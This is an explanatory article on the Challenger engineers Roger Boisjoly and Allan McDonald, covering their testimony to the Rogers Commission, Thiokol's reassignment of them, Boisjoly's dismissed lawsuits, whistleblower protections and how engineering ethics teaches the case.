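# Roger Boisjoly and Allan McDonald: the Challenger engineers who testified and what happened to them

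## How both men were reassigned, and how McDonald was restored

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart soon after its launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its two solid rocket boosters. Morton Thiokol, a company in Utah usually called Thiokol for short, designed and built the boosters for NASA, whose Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama managed the contract. Each booster came in segments that workers put together at the launch site. Two rubber O-rings sealed each of these connections, known as field joints.

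When Challenger broke apart, Allan McDonald was the director of Thiokol's solid rocket motor project and Roger Boisjoly was one of the company's specialists in booster seals. Both had opposed the launch because they feared that the O-rings would not seal in the cold. On the evening of 27 January Thiokol and NASA discussed the danger in a teleconference, with Boisjoly in Utah and McDonald at the launch site, the Kennedy Space Center in Florida. Thiokol at first advised NASA not to launch, but its managers reversed that advice after a private caucus of about half an hour.

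In February 1986 both men told the Rogers Commission, the presidential commission investigating the accident under William Rogers, how managers had overruled the advice not to launch. Within weeks the company had moved both men to jobs away from NASA.

### The new duties

Thiokol reassigned McDonald twice after he testified. Until then he had been working full time in Huntsville, Alabama, where Marshall's engineers were analysing the failure. Cal Wiggins, the general manager of Thiokol's space division, took him off the motor project, gave him a scheduling job and put his staff under someone who had once worked for McDonald. For a while McDonald reported to that person too. The company then brought Ed Dorsey out of retirement to replace Wiggins, and Dorsey made McDonald "Director of Special Projects". McDonald now reported directly to Dorsey but did not get his staff back. His job was to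 review failure data, help plan a full-scale test of the seals and make whatever recommendations he liked.

McDonald gave this account on 2 May at the last hearing of the Rogers Commission, formally the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (1986). He also described smaller exclusions. One of the first ideas for a repaired joint that Thiokol took to Marshall was his, but nobody asked him to come and support it, and he had to borrow a colleague's copy of the presentation. He learned of new failure data from talk in the hallway. He thought people kept it from him because they knew he disagreed with their conclusions.

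The disagreement was about temperature, and McDonald, the engineer Thiokol had sidelined, turned out to be right. Marshall had presented its findings on 10 April, and McDonald thought they put too much weight on mistakes in assembling the joint. He told the commissioners that Marshall's own test chart showed the O-rings failing in all ten tests at 25 degrees Fahrenheit and sealing in all seventeen at 55 degrees and above. General Donald Kutyna, a commission member, read the chart the same way.

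Boisjoly's removal was harder to see. In the Online Ethics Center's *Post-Disaster Treatment*, a memoir of these months, he wrote that managers sent him home to Utah after his public testimony of 25 February and kept his colleague Arnie Thompson at Marshall. They told him how important he was to the redesign and gave him the title of seal coordinator. He supplied technical information for the new designs, but other people presented it to NASA, sometimes after changing it without telling him. In mid-April he realised that this had been going on since mid-March. He wrote that he later learned Ed Garrison, the president of Thiokol's aerospace group, had ordered his isolation from NASA.

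### The hearing of 2 May

On the evening of 1 May, Garrison met the engineers and managers who were to appear before the commission the next day. As Boisjoly remembered it, Garrison rebuked him for airing the company's dirty laundry by handing memos about the seals to a commissioner in February. Garrison told the witnesses to keep telling the truth but to think about the best way to state it. Bob Ebeling, another engineer who had opposed the launch, defended Boisjoly and suggested that the company set up a new engineering group. Garrison snapped at Ebeling to stop telling him how to run the company.

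The session was closed and was about the history of the joint. William Rogers learned of the reassignments almost by accident when he asked who at Thiokol was working on the new design. Boisjoly, Ebeling and Brian Russell said they were. McDonald answered, "Part-time, when I can." Rogers asked what had changed, and after hearing about the two new jobs he asked whether McDonald had in effect been punished for being right. "I feel I was," McDonald said. Boisjoly told Rogers that he too was "on the sideline" as far as the customer was concerned, and called retaliation "a distinct possibility".

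Ebeling added that the company had dissolved the seal task force he managed and rebuilt it under another manager. When he challenged Dorsey about this, Dorsey replied that Ebeling had more work than he could handle, while the other manager had none because the shuttle was grounded. Ebeling said that this had seemed logical at the time, though he also thought the change had something to do with testifying. When Rogers spoke of demotion, Joe Kilminster, the vice president who had signed the recommendation to launch, said he knew of none. McDonald accepted that "demoted" was the wrong word: "They just took my people away and gave me a more menial job." Rogers withdrew the word, and McDonald added that the change had felt like a demotion.

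McDonald also told the commission about a visit from Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall. McDonald said that around 17 March, while some of the commissioners were at the Utah plant, Mulloy came into his office, slammed the door and demanded to know why he had given the commission information without going through Thiokol and NASA first. Mulloy, who was in the hearing room, said he had shaken McDonald's hand and had only wanted to know why McDonald now claimed to have kept protesting after the launch decision, when he had not taken those concerns to his own management. The commission never settled which account was right. Rogers, who had ruled that people involved in the launch decision should not run the investigation, told McDonald to forget anything Mulloy had said that sounded like an instruction.

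Rogers returned to the reassignments twice. He said the two men ought to be promoted, "not demoted or pushed aside", and asked Kilminster to tell the company's management that he found their treatment shocking. The commission then made the testimony public. A few days later, it brought both engineers back to Washington to comment on Marshall's final accident analysis, which neither had seen. Boisjoly handed in twelve pages of criticism, mostly about Marshall's attempts to play down the role of the cold.

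### Locke's explanations

After the transcript came out, more than thirty Democratic senators signed a letter of protest and NASA's inspector general opened an investigation, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Thiokol Aide Denies Pair Were Punished*, published on 21 May. Neither Boisjoly's memoir nor the company's June statement to Congress mentions any finding from the investigation.

Charles Locke, Thiokol's chairman and chief executive, made things worse in mid-May when he told the *Wall Street Journal* that the situation would be different once the commission had reported, because the company paid people to do productive work and "not to wander around the country gossiping with people". Slade Gorton, the Republican who chaired the Senate's space subcommittee, said he would be extremely concerned if that meant action against the two engineers after the investigation closed.

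On 16 May Locke, Garrison and the vice president in charge of the motor programme met privately with the engineers, who had asked for the meeting because some of their colleagues now blamed them for damaging the company. Boisjoly wrote that one side spoke much more candidly than the other, and that Locke made it sound as if the engineers were on probation and could earn forgiveness by working hard on the redesign. Boisjoly believed it was also at this meeting that Locke said the company had been doing fine until the two men talked about their jobs on 2 May.

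Four days later Garrison told Gorton and Senator Donald Riegle that Thiokol had not intended the transfers as punishment and that NASA had played no part in them. Riegle got the impression that the company was anxious to avoid "friction points" with the agency.

Locke gave the fullest account of the reassignments to the House Committee on Science and Technology on 17 June. He said that McDonald had spoken "candidly, but harshly" about NASA during the investigation, and that the company had decided he should do important work where he was less likely to deal with the agency directly. The company had to avoid friction while the two organisations redesigned the joint, and it had similar concerns about Boisjoly. Locke said he was sorry for his remarks in the press, which he attributed to frustration at a "misperception" of what the company had done. He criticised the company for not foreseeing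 how the moves would look, but did not say that the moves themselves had been wrong.

### Friction or retaliation

The company said it had wanted to protect a working relationship and had not wanted to hurt anyone. But retaliation, if it means harm to an employee's job or standing because of what the employee disclosed, doesn't require a wish to hurt. By Locke's own account, McDonald lost his contact with NASA to avoid friction over what he had told investigators about the agency. The reassignments also did harm, since McDonald lost his staff and both men lost the part of their work that reached the customer.

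Some facts favour the company. Locke told the House committee that several hundred people had changed duties since the accident, as the plant turned from making motors to investigating and redesigning them. Kilminster had moved too. Thompson had opposed the launch and contradicted his managers before the commission, yet Boisjoly confirmed on 2 May that Thompson was still in the same assignment. Testifying against management was therefore not enough on its own to get an engineer reassigned.

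McDonald and Boisjoly may have been treated differently because they volunteered information. McDonald had interrupted a February hearing from the back of the room to say that Thiokol's engineers had advised against launching, and had given a commissioner his own notes on likely causes of the failure. Boisjoly had handed over his memos in front of an unhappy company lawyer. This explanation is an inference, but it fits Garrison's complaint about dirty laundry and Locke's about gossip, neither of which concerned getting along with Marshall. Locke's remark to the *Wall Street Journal* is the stronger evidence, since he made it for publication and later apologised for it. Boisjoly is the only source for the meetings of 1 and 16 May.

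If McDonald's story about Mulloy is even roughly accurate, there was friction with NASA, but it came from NASA's side. Thiokol dealt with it by moving its own engineer. The general reorganisation may well explain what happened to Ebeling's task force, but it cannot explain the other two moves, because Locke singled those out and gave a separate reason.

### Congress and the restoration

On 14 May Edward Markey, a Democratic representative from Massachusetts, introduced House Joint Resolution 634. It would have barred Thiokol from NASA contracts and subcontracts until the Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit office, had ruled on the actions the company had allegedly taken against employees for informing the commission. The ban would have shut Thiokol out of the redesign and cut NASA off from the only manufacturer of the shuttle's boosters.

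McDonald's later audiences heard that the threat became law. *Natick hosts engineer who warned of Space Shuttle Challenger disaster* (Benson, 2017), an account of a talk McDonald gave at a US Army research centre, says the resolution passed both the House and the Senate and calls him the only person in American history to get a job back by act of Congress. The index to the *Congressional Record* does not support this. GovInfo's *Morton Thiokol, Inc* lists House remarks on the resolution on 14 and 20 May but no vote, and its *Markey, Edward J. (a Representative from Massachusetts)* records only that he introduced it. The resolution's title made the company's contracts wait on a finding but did not order anyone's reinstatement. Pressure from Congress restored McDonald, and seems to have been enough without a statute.

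The pressure to restore McDonald worked within about a month. Boisjoly said the restoration came after the senators' scolding. In its 9 June issue, Aviation Week (1986) listed a report on the reorganisation of Thiokol's Wasatch division in Utah. By 17 June McDonald was sitting beside Locke before the House committee as director of the "SRM (solid rocket motor) Verification Task Force".

Accounts of McDonald's restoration differ. Locke told the committee that McDonald's task force would lead the redesign. Boisjoly called the restoration superficial because McDonald had only regained his old job, without a promotion, and was not heading the redesign, despite what the company's press release implied. Boisjoly wrote that top managers were directing it, including some who had refused to face the faults of the original joint, and that some people who had kept silent were promoted. As an example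 of management's control, he described securing a hearing for a seal designed by the Gray Tool Company of Houston. Many engineers liked it, but management had already chosen the main configuration. According to later biographical accounts, however, McDonald was promoted to vice president of engineering and put in charge of redesigning the motors.

These accounts can mostly be reconciled by date. McDonald was still a director on 17 June 1986, so he became vice president after that. Boisjoly stopped working at Thiokol in July, and his description fits the restoration as it stood that summer. He had less opportunity to judge how much authority McDonald gained afterwards. It is Locke's word against Boisjoly's whether the task force led the work in its first weeks, and Locke had just been through a month of bad publicity.

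### McDonald's later career

The redesigned boosters first flew on Discovery on 29 September 1988. The new field joint had a metal lip that limited how far it could open under pressure, a third O-ring, and heaters to keep the seals warm. Engineers had fired full-scale motors and joints before the flight. McDonald had asked for a full-scale hot-fire test in his testimony on 2 May, and commissioner Joseph Sutter had insisted at the same hearing that nothing should fly again on the basis of ten-inch models. The boosters stayed in use until the last shuttle flight in 2011.

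Despite the success, resentment of McDonald's testimony held back his career at Thiokol, and the company gave him less prominent work through the 1990s. He retired in 2001, forty-two years after joining, and took up public speaking on ethics and decision-making. He told the Army audience in 2017 that he hated the word "whistleblower" and preferred "truth tellers". He died in Ogden, Utah, on 6 March 2021, aged 83.

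Five Thiokol engineers, McDonald, Boisjoly, Thompson, Russell and Ebeling, had led the call to delay the launch. Ebeling used to call the group the Five Lepers, Axios recalled on the disaster's fortieth anniversary in January 2026. He blamed himself for decades. In January 2016 he told NPR that God should not have picked him for the job, and listeners sent him letters of support. When he died that March, the *Washington Post* reported that he was at last free of the guilt. Thompson was still a supervisor of structures design when he went with the company to the House hearing in June 1986. Russell, who had said little during the teleconference, resolved never again to be afraid to speak up.

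Among the managers, Wiggins became Dorsey's assistant, and Jerald Mason, the senior executive in the caucus, took early retirement. By June, Carver Kennedy held Kilminster's post, and Kilminster was describing the booster programme as his former responsibility. At Marshall, Gerald Smith had replaced Mulloy as booster manager, and Mulloy retired from NASA that summer. Boisjoly was unimpressed by these changes and wrote in *Accountability* that there had been "zero accountability to date".

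### *Truth, Lies, and O-Rings*

McDonald published his own account, *Truth, Lies, and O-Rings*, in 2009 with the aerospace historian James R. Hansen. The book, more than 600 pages long, argues that NASA, under pressure to keep to its launch schedule, pushed Thiokol into reversing its advice, and that officials later tried to hide this. The Rogers Commission had already concluded in 1986 that Thiokol's managers changed their position at Marshall's urging, against the views of their engineers, to accommodate a major customer. Most of what the book adds is about the period after the commission finished its work in June 1986, when McDonald was there for the redesign and the return to flight.

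McDonald's evidence is largely what he saw and the papers he kept, which he gave to Chapman University in California in 2016. He was at the Kennedy Space Center for the teleconference and argued with Mulloy in person. But he was not in the Utah group's caucus, and he told the House committee in 1986 that he did not communicate with the group while it met. The book therefore relies on other people's accounts of the half-hour in which Thiokol changed its position.

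Michael Neufeld, reviewing it in the history of science journal *Isis* in 2010, credited McDonald with demolishing the cover-up at the risk of his livelihood, and wrote that NASA and Thiokol had treated him as "a traitor and pariah". That treatment is well documented, including by Locke's testimony, but the word "cover-up" is more contestable. According to Benson, McDonald himself told the Army audience that what NASA and Thiokol leaders said to the commission before he raised his hand was not necessarily inaccurate but was definitely misleading.

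## Boisjoly's departure, lawsuits and award

### Leaving Thiokol

McDonald went back to work on the boosters in the summer of 1986, while Boisjoly stopped working. In his memoir for the Online Ethics Center, Boisjoly traced his departure to the House hearing of 17 and 18 June. He wrote that two days of preparation with lawyers and public relations staff, followed by the testimony, were "almost more than I could withstand" on top of his treatment at work. About a month later he took time off on the advice of a company executive. While away, he realised that he could not face going back, and he told Thiokol so.

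Boisjoly began extended sick leave on 21 July 1986. On 18 January 1987 he qualified for long-term disability pay, which was 60% of his former salary and was due to stop after two years.

Boisjoly is the only source for these dates and figures and for the story of the executive's advice. The accounts of his health also go back to him. The *New York Times* obituary, quoted in Physics Today's *National newspapers remember the late rocket engineer Roger Boisjoly* (2012), listed headaches, double vision and depression, and added that he yelled at his daughters and skipped church to avoid people. McDonough (2021) wrote in *Roger Boisjoly ’60 Warned NASA of Potential Danger to the Space Shuttle*, an article for Boisjoly's old university, that he took medical leave for post-traumatic stress disorder and "resigned" soon afterwards. "Resigned" is loosely accurate, since he did tell the company that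 he would not return. If he did receive disability pay, someone besides Boisjoly accepted that he was unfit to work.

Boisjoly told the Deseret News ten years after the accident, for *Question is not what happened but why*, that many of his neighbours also worked at Thiokol, so staying at home did not get him away from the company. He said one colleague had warned that he would put his own children on Boisjoly's doorstep if Boisjoly wrecked the company. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Rogers Commission, hugged Boisjoly after he testified, and he later said "she was the only one".

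### The two suits

Boisjoly filed two suits against Thiokol on the first anniversary of the accident, according to the Deseret News' *Federal judge dismisses Boisjoly's lawsuits against Thiokol*. In one, he sought damages for himself. The other was a qui tam action under the False Claims Act, an 1863 law against defrauding the government. The act lets a private person sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of any money recovered.

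Boisjoly said he sued to get compensation for his lost salary and ruined career, and to warn executives that they would have to answer for decisions that killed people. He also wrote of a $10 million suit against NASA, but the 1988 court decision dealt only with the two suits against Thiokol.

Newspapers disagreed about how much money Boisjoly sought. The Deseret News put the total at $3 billion: $1 billion for the astronauts' deaths, $1 million for his own health and career, and $2 billion in tax money under the qui tam action. The Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988) also gave $3 billion. An earlier report, the Los Angeles Times' *Justice Dept. Won’t Join Thiokol Suit*, had said $4 billion without breaking it down. Three billion is the better figure because the $1 billion claim for the astronauts' deaths matches the "billion dollar law suit" that Boisjoly described, though he gave no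 sum for the qui tam action.

The Los Angeles Times' *FBI Probing Builder of Challenger Boosters* reported that a court document, apparently filed by accident, revealed that the FBI was conducting a criminal investigation of Thiokol with the help of informants among its employees. The court sealed the document soon after reporters began asking about it. The Justice Department then declined to join Boisjoly's suit, saying that after reviewing his allegations it saw "not sufficient basis for it to enter the case at this time" and that he was free to go on alone. The Los Angeles Times took this as a sign that the department was not prepared to act on the FBI's investigation either, though the department's statement did not mention the investigation.

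### Why the private suit failed

Boisjoly had sued in Washington, but the cases moved to the federal court in Utah, where Judge David Winder heard arguments on 23 February 1988. His ruling came out on 2 September, although the law reports date it 13 September. Winder (1988), in *Boisjoly v. Morton Thiokol, Inc*, dismissed every contested claim "with prejudice", which meant that Boisjoly could not file them again. The two sides had agreed to drop the racketeering counts without prejudice, so those alone stayed open. (The Deseret News wrongly reported that these were the defamation and conspiracy claims.)

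Thiokol won on the pleadings, the written statements that open a lawsuit, so no court ever tried the facts of Boisjoly's case. At that stage a judge takes the plaintiff's factual allegations as true and decides whether the law would give a remedy for them. Judge Winder ruled that Boisjoly's complaint, even if true, did not amount to a claim he could win. He did not find that the company had treated Boisjoly well or that its managers had been honest, although a Thiokol spokesman, going on rumours of the ruling, said that it "vindicates us completely".

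Boisjoly claimed that Thiokol's spokesmen had defamed him by portraying him ever since the accident as a disgruntled employee whose views deserved no weight. Utah law required him to identify the defamatory words, at least roughly, and for this portrayal he had identified none. He also cited a January 1987 interview in which a spokesman told the engineering magazine *Spectrum* that Boisjoly was "impatient" and had tried to use vendors and subcontractors in ways that violated the company's government contracts. Because Boisjoly had not listed any particular financial loss, he could win only if the words were damaging enough for a court to presume that they had harmed him professionally. Winder thought that "impatient" clearly did not meet this standard and that the remark about vendors was a closer question. But that remark could mean that Boisjoly had made an innocent mistake, and in Utah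 a statement that could be read innocently could not support the claim.

In his written arguments, Boisjoly tried to add a remark by Locke, who had said that because the engineers were testifying to the commission and "being somewhat critical of NASA", it was in everyone's interest to remove them from daily contact with the agency. The remark was a poor basis for a defamation claim, since Locke had said nothing against Boisjoly's competence, but it was much better evidence of retaliation. However, only one of Boisjoly's claims concerned the treatment of witnesses, and it failed for a reason unrelated to the evidence.

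For his claim of intentional infliction of emotional distress, Boisjoly had to show that Thiokol had treated him in a way that was meant to cause distress, or that any reasonable person would have known would cause it. The conduct also had to be outrageous by ordinary standards of decency. He said that the disaster and the way he was treated afterwards had disabled him with post-traumatic stress disorder and depression.

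Boisjoly's first argument was that Thiokol had recommended the launch against his advice, knowing the strain he was under. Judge Winder called it "ridiculous" to suggest that the company had aimed the recommendation at Boisjoly. No one could have foreseen his distress without knowing that the shuttle would explode, and Winder refused to believe that Thiokol or NASA had known that and gone ahead.

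The second argument concerned what Thiokol did after the accident, and the judge was less dismissive of it. He wrote that threatening an employee's job, discrediting him and removing him from an important position was "certainly not desirable behavior". But the claim required conduct beyond all possible bounds of decency, a standard most workplace retaliation would not have met, and he held that Thiokol's conduct did not meet it. Other courts had rejected similar claims from employees who alleged harassment, wrongful demotion and attacks on their character in the press.

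In his broader conspiracy claim, Boisjoly alleged that NASA and Thiokol had agreed to hide the boosters' defects from Congress, the public, the crews and the insurers to keep money flowing and competitors out. Civil conspiracy requires an agreement to do something unlawful and a resulting injury to the plaintiff. Most of the injuries Boisjoly listed, including the astronauts' deaths and the waste of public money, were to other people, so he had no right to recover for them. The attack on his reputation was an injury to him, but he was already suing over it in the same case. Winder saw conspiracy as a way to hold a second party liable for someone else's wrong, but Thiokol was the only defendant.

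In his antitrust claim, Boisjoly argued that Thiokol's position as the only supplier of the boosters had led to a bad joint, that the joint had caused the accident, and that the accident and the company's campaign against him had ended his career. Antitrust law protects buyers and competitors from the effects of monopoly, and federal courts, including the appeals court whose rulings bound Utah, had almost always refused to let employees sue under it. The judge held that, in any case, Boisjoly's injury was too remote from the monopoly, and rejected the claim under Utah's own antitrust act on the same reasoning.

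Boisjoly's remaining claim, obstruction and witness tampering, was the closest to his real grievance. He alleged that Thiokol had removed him from a job dealing directly with NASA's investigators and had publicly threatened his position. Federal criminal law forbids people to obstruct an agency's investigation, or to intimidate or retaliate against a witness. Winder held that these laws gave Boisjoly no right to sue, and he did not consider whether Thiokol had broken them. He reasoned that Congress had left enforcement to the government, through fines and prison, restraining orders at the request of the Attorney General, and restitution after a conviction. When Congress rewrote the witness laws in 1982, it knew that courts had refused to let victims sue under the older version, and it still did not add a right to sue.

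### Why the fraud suit failed

Regardless of how Thiokol had treated him, Boisjoly had to show in the qui tam action that the company had made a false or fraudulent claim for payment from the government. He alleged that it had sold NASA boosters it knew were defective, falsely certified that Challenger was safe to launch in the cold, and, after the disaster, accepted a $75 million bonus awarded partly for its contribution to safety.

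Boisjoly gave no details of when or how Thiokol had made false claims for the boosters, which was enough for that part of the case to fail. A more detailed complaint would still have failed for Winder's second reason, which was that NASA, by Boisjoly's own account, had also known about the defects and so had not been deceived when it paid for the boosters. The judge reviewed the history in the Rogers Commission's report. Thiokol had shared test results with NASA from the 1970s which showed that the joint did not behave as its designers had predicted. In 1980 a committee set up by NASA raised concerns about the design, and NASA replied that the safety factors were adequate. Thiokol also told NASA when it found signs of leakage in boosters recovered after flights.

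Boisjoly undermined his own case by alleging that NASA and Thiokol had hidden the danger together, which made it hard to argue that Thiokol had hidden it from NASA. The ruling was narrow and did not require a plaintiff to show that the government was ignorant of the danger.

One can fairly object that NASA was not a single customer with shared knowledge, since the Rogers Commission had found that officials at Marshall did not pass the engineers' warnings up to the people who made the final launch decision. The objection is weak for the joint's basic design, which NASA's own committee had discussed in 1980, but stronger for the events of the night before the launch.

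For that night, Boisjoly's case relied on the recommendation that Kilminster had signed after the caucus. Judge Winder read it as an engineering judgment about launching in colder weather than before. He held that it could not be a false claim because it was not a statement of fact that could be true or false. This reasoning alone doesn't answer Boisjoly's allegation that managers certified the launch as safe when they knew better, since people can lie about what they believe. Winder's other ground answers it more directly. Thiokol had told NASA about its concerns, and NASA had then pressed it for a different answer, so the officials who received the recommendation already knew why the engineers opposed the launch.

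Boisjoly's claim that the bonus was fraudulent failed with the others because it also depended on his argument that the boosters did not meet the contract. The judge left each side to pay its own costs.

### Protection in 1986 and now

Boisjoly sued over defamation and monopoly partly because no law fitted what had happened to him. In 1986 federal law protected whistleblowers in only some industries. That July, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *The False Claims Reform Act of 1985* (1986) listed eight safety and environmental laws with such protection, covering matters such as surface mining, nuclear energy, clean air and drinking water, but none dealt with spacecraft. Some employees sued in state courts instead. John Maxson, a software specialist on the shuttle programme, sued Lockheed for wrongful termination in California in December 1986, saying that the company had fired him partly for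 raising safety questions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Region* (1986). Boisjoly's case differed from Maxson's because Thiokol had never fired him.

The Senate committee wanted to protect employees who exposed fraud by government contractors. One of its witnesses, Robert Wityczak, had refused to keep charging his time to the wrong accounts at Rockwell International. He said his superiors shut him out of meetings, limited his access to documents and had him sweep floors and make coffee before firing him. The committee's bill therefore covered threats, harassment and demotion as well as dismissal. It provided for reinstatement, back pay with interest and compensation for other losses.

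Congress amended the False Claims Act on 27 October 1986, too late to help Boisjoly much. Thiokol had isolated him in the spring, and he had been on sick leave since July. The Senate Judiciary Committee's bill protected people who investigated, started or helped with a false claims action, and the committee asked courts to read that broadly. But Boisjoly's memos and testimony had been about a dangerous joint, and he did not bring a fraud case until January 1987. Had he met the bill's conditions, he could have lost the fraud case and still been protected, because the committee said that an employee needed only a good-faith belief that the employer had violated the act. The two sides argued at length before Judge Winder over whether the amendments applied to earlier events. Winder did not have to decide, because the definition of a false claim had hardly changed.

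An engineer in Boisjoly's position would now have a much better case. The main law is 10 U.S.C. 4701, which NASA's *Subpart 1803.9—Contractor Employee Whistleblower Protections* (2014) applies to the agency's contractors. It forbids a contractor to discharge, demote or otherwise discriminate against an employee for disclosing what the employee reasonably believes is evidence of certain kinds of wrongdoing or of "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". The employee does not have to prove fraud or show that the employer's conduct was outrageous. A company cannot normally excuse a reprisal by saying that a government official asked for it.

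The employee has three years to complain to NASA's inspector general, who normally has 180 days to investigate and report. The head of NASA can then order the contractor to reinstate the employee with back pay and cover legal costs. If NASA refuses or takes too long, the employee can sue the contractor in federal court and ask for a jury. Boisjoly had no such procedure available to him in 1988.

Even under this law, Boisjoly's lawyers would have to show that Thiokol punished him for a protected disclosure. The law protects disclosures to particular people, including members of Congress, inspectors general, courts, NASA's contract managers and company officials responsible for dealing with misconduct, but the list does not include a presidential commission. Boisjoly's warnings to Marshall during the teleconference would probably count, but Thiokol moved him after he had testified to the commission.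 His lawyers would have to argue either that the commission's inquiry was an "administrative proceeding" about abuse on a NASA contract, which the law also covers, or that the company was punishing him for the earlier warnings as well. Locke's remark about witnesses who criticised NASA would be valuable evidence of motive, but the lawyers would first have to establish that the testimony was protected.

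### The AAAS award

In 1988, the year he lost in court, Boisjoly received the Scientific Freedom and Responsibility Award from the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS). According to AAAS's *About the Award*, it honours scientists, engineers and their organisations for exemplary conduct in challenging circumstances, which can include acting to protect public safety.

The citation praised Boisjoly's "exemplary and repeated efforts to fulfill his professional responsibilities as an engineer". It mentioned his warnings about life-threatening design problems and his steadfast advice against the launch, both from before the accident. It did not mention his testimony, although he had lost his place in the redesign because of it.

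The other recipient that year was Richard Garwin, a physicist at IBM who had long advised the government on national security. Garwin later received the National Medal of Science, partly for that advice, as the NSF's *Richard L. Garwin* records.

Boisjoly's university also gave him a distinguished alumni award in 1987, and the National Space Society honoured him for integrity and courage. McDonough found it ironic that NASA sent Boisjoly a certificate of appreciation for his help with the accident investigation.

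### Forensic engineer and lecturer

Boisjoly never went back to building rockets. He set up as a forensic engineer, investigating why things failed, often for use in court. The Online Archive of California's *Series 1, Roger Boisjoly papers* lists the files of his business, Boisjoly Engineering, from 1987 to 2003. By 1996 he was working for lawyers in product liability cases. He told the Deseret News that any design that could go wrong would eventually fail, whether a toaster or a spacecraft.

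Pennisi's *Challenger's Whistle-Blower*, a January 1990 profile in *The Scientist*, described Boisjoly as admired by the public but shunned by his own profession while he tried to start several new careers. The most visible was lecturing. He spoke about Challenger at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in January 1987, the month he filed his suits, and went on to give more than 300 talks on ethics and organisational behaviour to companies, universities and professional groups. He was still running workshops in his last years, according to the Online Ethics Center's *Roger Boisjoly*.

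Boisjoly remained critical of NASA. After the shuttle Columbia broke up on re-entry in 2003, killing another seven astronauts, he said that the agency was beyond reform and that the government should abolish it. He also wanted some of its officials indicted for manslaughter, saying that mismanagement would continue "until somebody gets sent to hard rock hotel".

Boisjoly died of cancer in Utah on 6 January 2012, aged 73. Only local papers reported his death at the time, and the *New York Times* obituary appeared four weeks later.

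## What engineering ethics has made of the case

### How the story became a lesson

Within a year of the accident, Boisjoly was using it to teach. His January 1987 talk at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) became a paper for the American Society of Mechanical Engineers that autumn, and Jagruti Patel and Phil Sarin later turned it into a web exercise. The Online Ethics Center version divides the story into seven episodes, from the first leaks to the explosion, and after each one students consider what they would have done in Boisjoly's place. It is part of a collection called "Engineers and Scientists Behaving Well".

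McDonald began lecturing on ethics even earlier, at Brigham Young University in December 1986. His lecture included a 1967 passage in which Adolph Ackerman wrote that engineers must tell what they know through normal channels first and, when these fail, "through whatever avenues we can find". Boisjoly took the passage from the lecture for *Professional Responsibility and Conduct* and called its advice timeless.

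In 1989 Russell Boisjoly, Ellen Foster Curtis and Eugene Mellican brought the case to business ethicists with an article in the *Journal of Business Ethics*. They argued that large organisations dilute individual responsibility and used Roger Boisjoly's story to reassert it. When Roger Boisjoly returned to MIT that year to give his *Engineering Ethics* talk, his host said that the AAAS prize was for his actions after the accident, which the citation had left out.

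Teachers now have plenty of material on the case. Texas A&M University's *The Space Shuttle Challenger Disaster* (2017), an instructor's guide, attributes the disaster to the booster's design and a lack of cold-weather testing as well as poor communication. In TU Delft's *The Challenger launch decision*, students act out the teleconference on the eve of the launch. The exercise reduces the 34 participants to seven, including Boisjoly but not McDonald. In a Philosophy News lesson plan, students consider whether Boisjoly should have done more.

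Hoke (2012), writing for civil engineers, discussed Boisjoly alongside other engineers, including one who had paid a public official to win contracts. The grouping is odd, but each later told his story to students and colleagues.

Researchers can compare the two men's stories with their papers, both held at Chapman University. Boisjoly left Thiokol with fourteen boxes of notes and documents from his seven years there, and gave Chapman six boxes of papers in 2010.

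### Were they whistleblowers?

Weil, in *Whistleblowing*, an essay from around the tenth anniversary of the disaster, called Boisjoly perhaps the best-known whistleblower but had trouble explaining why he was one. A whistleblower usually goes outside approved channels to warn of future harm. On the night before the launch, Boisjoly warned his own managers and their customer, NASA, and he and the other engineers in Utah accepted the managers' decision once it was made. McDonald kept arguing at Kennedy after the decision. Weil thought this probably did break procedure, yet it did not earn McDonald the label of whistleblower.

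Boisjoly testified in a lawful forum about a disaster that had already happened. Weil argued that he was still a whistleblower because he had departed from the company's approved account, even if he had kept to approved channels. She also suggested that retaliation might be part of the definition. But the label would then depend on the employer's behaviour, and both men would have disclosed the same things even if Thiokol had promoted them, as Rogers wanted.

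Weil did not mention an earlier disclosure that makes the question easier to answer. On 19 February 1986, in a hotel room near Marshall, Boisjoly described the teleconference to Daniel Zwerdling of NPR, while Ebeling gave Howard Berkes the same account in Utah. Thiokol had ordered them not to talk publicly, and they spoke on condition that NPR did not name them. Berkes recounted this in Michigan Public's *40 years after Challenger* (2026). Boisjoly had already testified behind closed doors, but the public learned the details from NPR's broadcast the next day. That interview was whistleblowing by any ordinary definition. McDonald's interruption of a closed hearing is harder to classify, because the commission was entitled to the information but nobody had asked him for it.

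Whether they were right to speak is a separate matter. The usual test comes from the business ethicist Richard De George, whose conditions The Ethics Centre's *Corporate whistleblowing* describes as the standard framework:

1. The firm's product or policy will do serious harm to employees or the public.
2. The employee has reported the threat to an immediate supervisor.
3. If the supervisor does nothing, the employee has tried the firm's other internal channels, up to the board if necessary.
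4. The employee has documented evidence that would convince a reasonable, impartial observer.
5. The employee has good reason to think that going public will bring about the necessary change.

For De George, the first three conditions make whistleblowing permissible, and all five together make it a duty.

Before the launch, Boisjoly came close to meeting the first three conditions. In July 1985 he warned Thiokol's vice president of engineering in writing that a failed joint could kill the crew, and in August the company briefed NASA headquarters on its problems with the seals. He had not gone to Locke or the board, and on the last night he had only hours to do so. The fourth condition is much harder to satisfy, because his evidence had not convinced Marshall's engineers. As for the fifth, a staff engineer who telephoned a newspaper that night would have had little chance of stopping the countdown.

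His disclosures after the launch do better, if the harm considered includes harm on future flights. His managers already knew everything he had to say, the commission was in a position to act, and he had documents. Boisjoly later said that he was the only person with notes made during the pivotal meeting, and that because of his memos the investigators had to look at management as well as the hardware. Weil quoted this as a reason for potential whistleblowers to keep full records.

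Davis (1996), in *Some Paradoxes of Whistleblowing*, rejected this approach. According to Ethics Sage's *When should you blow the whistle*, the standard theory obliges people to prevent serious harm when they can do so with little sacrifice. Davis objected that whistleblowers usually sacrifice a great deal, that they often fail, and that sometimes there is no harm left to prevent. Boisjoly, for example, testified after the seven crew members had died.

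That last objection is weaker than it looks. The shuttle was going to fly again, and that spring Marshall was still playing down the cold as a cause. Testimony about temperature could affect the redesign and help protect later crews.

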